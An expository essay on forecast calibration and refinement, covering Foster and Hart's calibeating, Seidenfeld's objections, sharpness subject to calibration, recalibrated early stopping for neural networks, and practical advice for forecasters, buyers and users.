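Foster and Hart call their running-average correction "calibeating" because, in the long run, its forecasts beat a reference forecaster's Brier score by at least the reference's miscalibration. Each new forecast is the share of wet days among the past days on which the reference forecaster, A, gave the same probability as today. If A says 90%, and it has rained on 13 of the 20 earlier days when A said 90%, the new forecast is 65%. The first time A uses a probability, the new forecast can be any number from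 0% to 100%.

Learning along the way has a cost, because the early averages rest on few days. For the Brier score, the $i$-th day in a group adds at most $1/i$ to the total shortfall compared with knowing the final average from the start. Over $n$ days these amounts add up to at most $\ln n+1$, so the average shortfall per day shrinks towards zero. In their 2026 paper, Foster and Hart prove a similar bound for many other scoring rules:

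$$0\le\text{score of the new forecasts}-\text{refinement loss of the reference}\le 2|B|\,\frac{\ln t+1}{t}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of days, and $|B|$ is the number of different forecasts that the reference uses, which must be finite. If every forecast were different, there would be no past days with the same forecast to average. The scoring rule must be proper, and its penalties may change no faster than the forecast does (a "1-Lipschitz" rule). If they can change up to $M$ times as fast, the bound is $M$ times as large. The bound holds for any weather, including weather that changes over time or reacts to the forecasts.

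For the Brier score of a yes-or-no event, Foster and Hart's earlier paper gives a bound half this size. Forecaster A uses two numbers, so the shortfall after 100 days is at most 0.112. Calibeating A therefore gives a Brier score of at most 0.262, whatever the order of wet and dry days, compared with A's 0.336. It doesn't guarantee a better score than B's 0.210. For a reference that uses 11 numbers, the bound after 1,000 days is 0.087, more than the total miscalibration of many forecasters. The actual shortfall is often much smaller, but Foster and Hart show that no procedure can guarantee that it shrinks faster than $\ln t/t$.

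The same procedure can calibeat several forecasters at once by averaging the outcomes on past days when each of them gave the same forecast as today. This also uses information that none of them has alone. But two forecasters with 11 possible forecasts each give up to 121 combinations, so each average uses fewer days.

### When the running average fails

The bound doesn't cover users who act when a forecast reaches a threshold, as the earlier example of alternating wet and dry days showed. If the reference forecast is the same every day, and a user guesses rain whenever the new forecast is at least 50%, the result on such days is as bad as possible for that user.

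| Day | New forecast | User's guess | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Rain | Dry |
| 2 | 0% | Dry | Rain |
| 3 | 50% | Rain | Dry |
| 4 | 33% | Dry | Rain |
| 5 | 50% | Rain | Dry |
| 6 | 40% | Dry | Rain |

The first forecast is arbitrary, and each later one is the average of past outcomes. The user is wrong every day for as long as the pattern continues, but would have been wrong on only half of the days with a constant forecast of 50%. Yet the Brier score after 100 days is 0.268, close to the constant forecast's 0.250. The Brier score is only slightly worse because the forecasts stay near 50%, but they keep falling on the wrong side of it, and this user's decisions depend only on the side.

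### Complete calibeating

Which of two forecasters scores better can also depend on the scoring rule, even when both are calibrated. Foster and Hart give an example with ten days, five of them wet. The reference forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on five days, one of them wet, and 80% on the other five, four of them wet. A rival gives 100% on two wet days, 0% on two dry days, and 50% on the remaining six, three of them wet. The rival has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, so it calibeats the reference. But under the spherical scoring rule, another standard proper rule, the reference scores very slightly better.

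The difference is larger for some users. If protection costs 5 and unprotected rain costs 10, a user who believes the reference pays 35 over the ten days and one who believes the rival pays 40. The two forecasters are informative about different days, and scoring rules vary in how they weight those differences. By contrast, a low Brier miscalibration limits every user's regret.

Sorting the days by both sets of forecasts, which solved the threshold problem earlier, also solves this one. Foster and Hart call it complete calibeating. In the ten-day example, the combination reveals everything:

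| Reference | Rival | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 1 wet day |
| 20% | 50% | 3 dry days |
| 20% | 0% | 1 dry day |
| 80% | 100% | 1 wet day |
| 80% | 50% | 3 wet days |
| 80% | 0% | 1 dry day |

Someone who hears both forecasters can protect on exactly the five wet days and pay 25. The rival is calibrated overall, but its 50% does not match the frequency of rain for either of the reference's two forecasts.

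A forecaster who completely calibeats the reference is calibrated within every such combination. Let $U$ and $V$ be the face-value result and decision value of the new forecasts, and $V_{\text{both}}$ the decision value of both forecasts together. Foster and Hart split the user's total loss from believing the new forecasts into two parts:

$$V_{\text{both}}-U=(V-U)+(V_{\text{both}}-V).$$

The first part is the calibration regret, and the second is how much the reference would still add for someone who already uses the new forecasts. For the rival in the example, the first part is 0 and the second is 15 over the ten days. Complete calibeating drives both parts to zero in the long run for every user with limited stakes.

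One way to achieve this is to run the randomising procedure separately for each number that the reference forecaster states, but the bound then tightens slowly. If the reference and the new forecaster each use 11 numbers, the bound has to cover 121 combinations, and after 10,000 days it still allows a Brier shortfall of about 0.13.

### The case for calibration

These procedures help only if somebody keeps the record and applies them, and most users don't. A patient who hears a risk estimate once, before one operation, can't learn from experience how to interpret the model's estimates. Even regular users would each have to work out the same correction, which the forecaster could make once for everyone.

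Calibration also serves users with different thresholds, since a calibrated forecaster causes none of them regret. Greater refinement doesn't help all of them if the labels are wrong, as A's users would find. Switching to a calibrated forecaster with a better Brier score can still cost some users money, as the ten-day example shows.

Calibration is also not always easy to add later. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a record of 1,000 forecasts contains about ten events, and the observed frequency typically differs from the true chance by 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of its value. For a rare disaster, there may be no useful record. A forecaster then has to get the numbers roughly right from the start by reasoning about the event.

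### Sharpness subject to calibration

In a well-known principle that includes both goals, Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. They conjecture that this is equivalent to issuing ideal forecasts, which state the true distribution given everything anyone could know, but they deliberately don't specify how strong the calibration must be.

"Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness" uses 10,000 simulated outcomes to show why calibration isn't enough. For each outcome, the computer draws a number that represents the current state of the atmosphere, then draws the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster knows the centre and gives that curve as the forecast. Another forecaster always gives the same, wider curve, based on the long-run distribution. Both pass the usual test of probabilistic calibration,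 as do two others with deliberately distorted forecasts. But the range that should contain 90% of outcomes is 3.3 units wide for the ideal forecaster and 4.7 for the one who uses the long-run distribution.

For a yes-or-no event, the principle has a simple justification. A calibrated forecaster's resolution equals the variance of the stated probabilities, so

$$\text{Brier score}=\bar p(1-\bar p)-\operatorname{Var}(X).$$

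Among calibrated forecasters for the same days, the sharpest by this measure therefore has the best Brier score. Weaker forms of calibration don't guarantee this. Where it rains on half of the days, a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0% and 100% gets the average forecast right and is as sharp as possible, but is wrong about half the time.

The principle is more useful for preparing a forecast than for choosing between finished ones. A user who applies it to forecasts that nobody will recalibrate would choose B over F, whose 90% should be 60%, although F is better for users with thresholds between 10% and 60%. If the forecaster can recalibrate F before publishing, the principle leads to the right choice, because recalibrated F is much sharper than B.

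### Seidenfeld's objections

Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, doubts that calibration can show whose probabilities are more reliable. One objection is that surveys comparing people's stated probabilities with how often they are right can be useless if the analyst ignores how the questions are connected. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 70% chance of rain in each of 100 neighbouring towns, and a single storm will reach either all of them or none. The observed frequency will be 100% or 0%, so the forecaster will look badly calibrated either way. Correcting future forecasts to match that frequency would make them worse.

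Seidenfeld argues that calibration fails as a standard even over a long record. Dawid's theorem implies that coherent forecasters who learn the outcomes as they go are each almost certain of being calibrated in the long run, however much they disagree about the next outcome. The prospect of long-run calibration therefore gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another.

In the short run, forecasters scored on calibration have a reason to hide what they know. Suppose the chance of rain is 90% on five days and 10% on five others, and the forecaster knows which are which. Honest forecasts have an expected miscalibration of 0.018. Saying 50% on all ten days halves this to 0.009, because chance shifts the frequency of rain less over ten days than over five. But that forecast doesn't separate the likely wet days from the likely dry ones, and the expected Brier score worsens from 0.09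 to 0.25.

These are strong objections to ranking or paying forecasters by calibration, but they don't weaken the case for giving users calibrated numbers. An employer can pay forecasters by the Brier score, under which they expect their best score when they report the probabilities they believe, and still check the forecasts' calibration before publishing them.

### Training for refinement, then calibrating

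The same choice arises when a neural network learns to forecast. The network usually goes through its training examples many times. After each pass, the developer scores it on separate validation examples, and eventually keeps the version with the best score. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, point out that this score combines miscalibration and refinement loss, which usually reach their lowest points at different times. The version with the best score then minimizes neither of them.

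A network often becomes overconfident on new examples because it learns to separate its training examples almost perfectly, so more extreme probabilities keep improving its training score. It may still be getting better at telling new cases apart, so the researchers recalibrate it with temperature scaling after every pass through the training data. They keep the version with the best validation score after this correction and recalibrate that version for use.

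Suppose an early version of a network forecasts like B and a later one like A. Ordinary stopping would keep the early version, because B's Brier score is 0.210 and A's is 0.336. Stopping by refinement would keep the later one, which scores 0.150 after perfect recalibration. The choice also depends on the recalibration method. Temperature scaling can't move A's 60% below 50%, so A's logarithmic score would improve only to about 0.69, which is still worse than B's 0.61. Platt scaling would lower A's score to 0.46, so the later version would correctly be kept. Berta and colleagues also note that temperature scaling may need a second adjustable number when one outcome is more common than the other.

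They tested the idea on two kinds of image-recognition network, training each ten times on each of three collections of pictures. Each run made 300 passes through the training pictures, with 10% of the pictures set aside for validation. Adding temperature scaling to ordinary stopping improved the logarithmic score on new pictures considerably, and choosing the version of the network by its score after temperature scaling improved it further. Choosing by accuracy, which also ignores miscalibration, gave less consistent results.

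A second test used 196 tabular datasets, each with 1,000 to 100,000 cases, and three types of model, including boosted trees. For each dataset, the researchers tried 30 settings on each of five random splits and averaged the results over the splits. The new rule usually helped on the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases. Results were noisier on smaller or easier datasets, as one would expect when the same few validation cases are used to choose the settings, the stopping point and the correction.

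The researchers also analysed a simplified problem mathematically, in which a linear model classifies cases from two equally common groups with bell-shaped distributions. The model's "expertise" depends only on the direction of its weights, and its "confidence" on their size. The model is calibrated when its expertise and confidence are equal. A model with an expertise of 2 misclassifies 16% of cases. If its confidence is 4, halving the weights makes it calibrated without changing how it sorts the cases. The researchers proved that, for models of this type trained on many variables, the training setting that minimises miscalibration generally differs from the one that minimises refinement loss.

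This is good evidence that models should learn to separate cases first, provided there is enough data to recalibrate them afterwards. However, the experiments measured scores and didn't measure anyone's decisions. The advice matters less for models trained on each example only once, which are often well calibrated already. They tend to lose that calibration when developers fine-tune them on a small set of examples over several passes.

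### Advice for forecasters, buyers and users

A forecaster who serves the public should work on refinement first but calibrate before publishing. Refinement comes first because recalibration cannot add information that the forecasts lack. Calibration matters before publication because most users will take the stated probability at face value. If the record of past forecasts is too short to support a correction, it is safer to fix only large and obvious errors. Any correction should also avoid assigning the same probability to forecasts that may call for different actions.

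A buyer's choice should depend on whether they can recalibrate the forecasts. A company with A's past record and someone to analyse it should prefer A, while a buyer who has to use the forecasts unadjusted should prefer B. Buyers who already have one forecaster should consider what a second would add rather than which has the better score. In the ten-day example, neither forecaster is outstanding alone, but together they identify every wet day.

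A user with one fixed decision should judge forecasts by whether they lead to the right action, rather than by overall calibration or refinement. F's overstated 90%, for example, does no harm to a user whose threshold is 40%. To choose between forecasters, the user should compare the losses that would have resulted from following each one in this decision. If the record is long enough, the user can also look for the cutoff on a forecaster's own scale that would have led to the smallest loss. For a user with a threshold of 40%, any cutoff between 60% and 90% works with A's forecasts, and the user doesn't need to know that the event happens only 60% of the time when A forecasts 90%.
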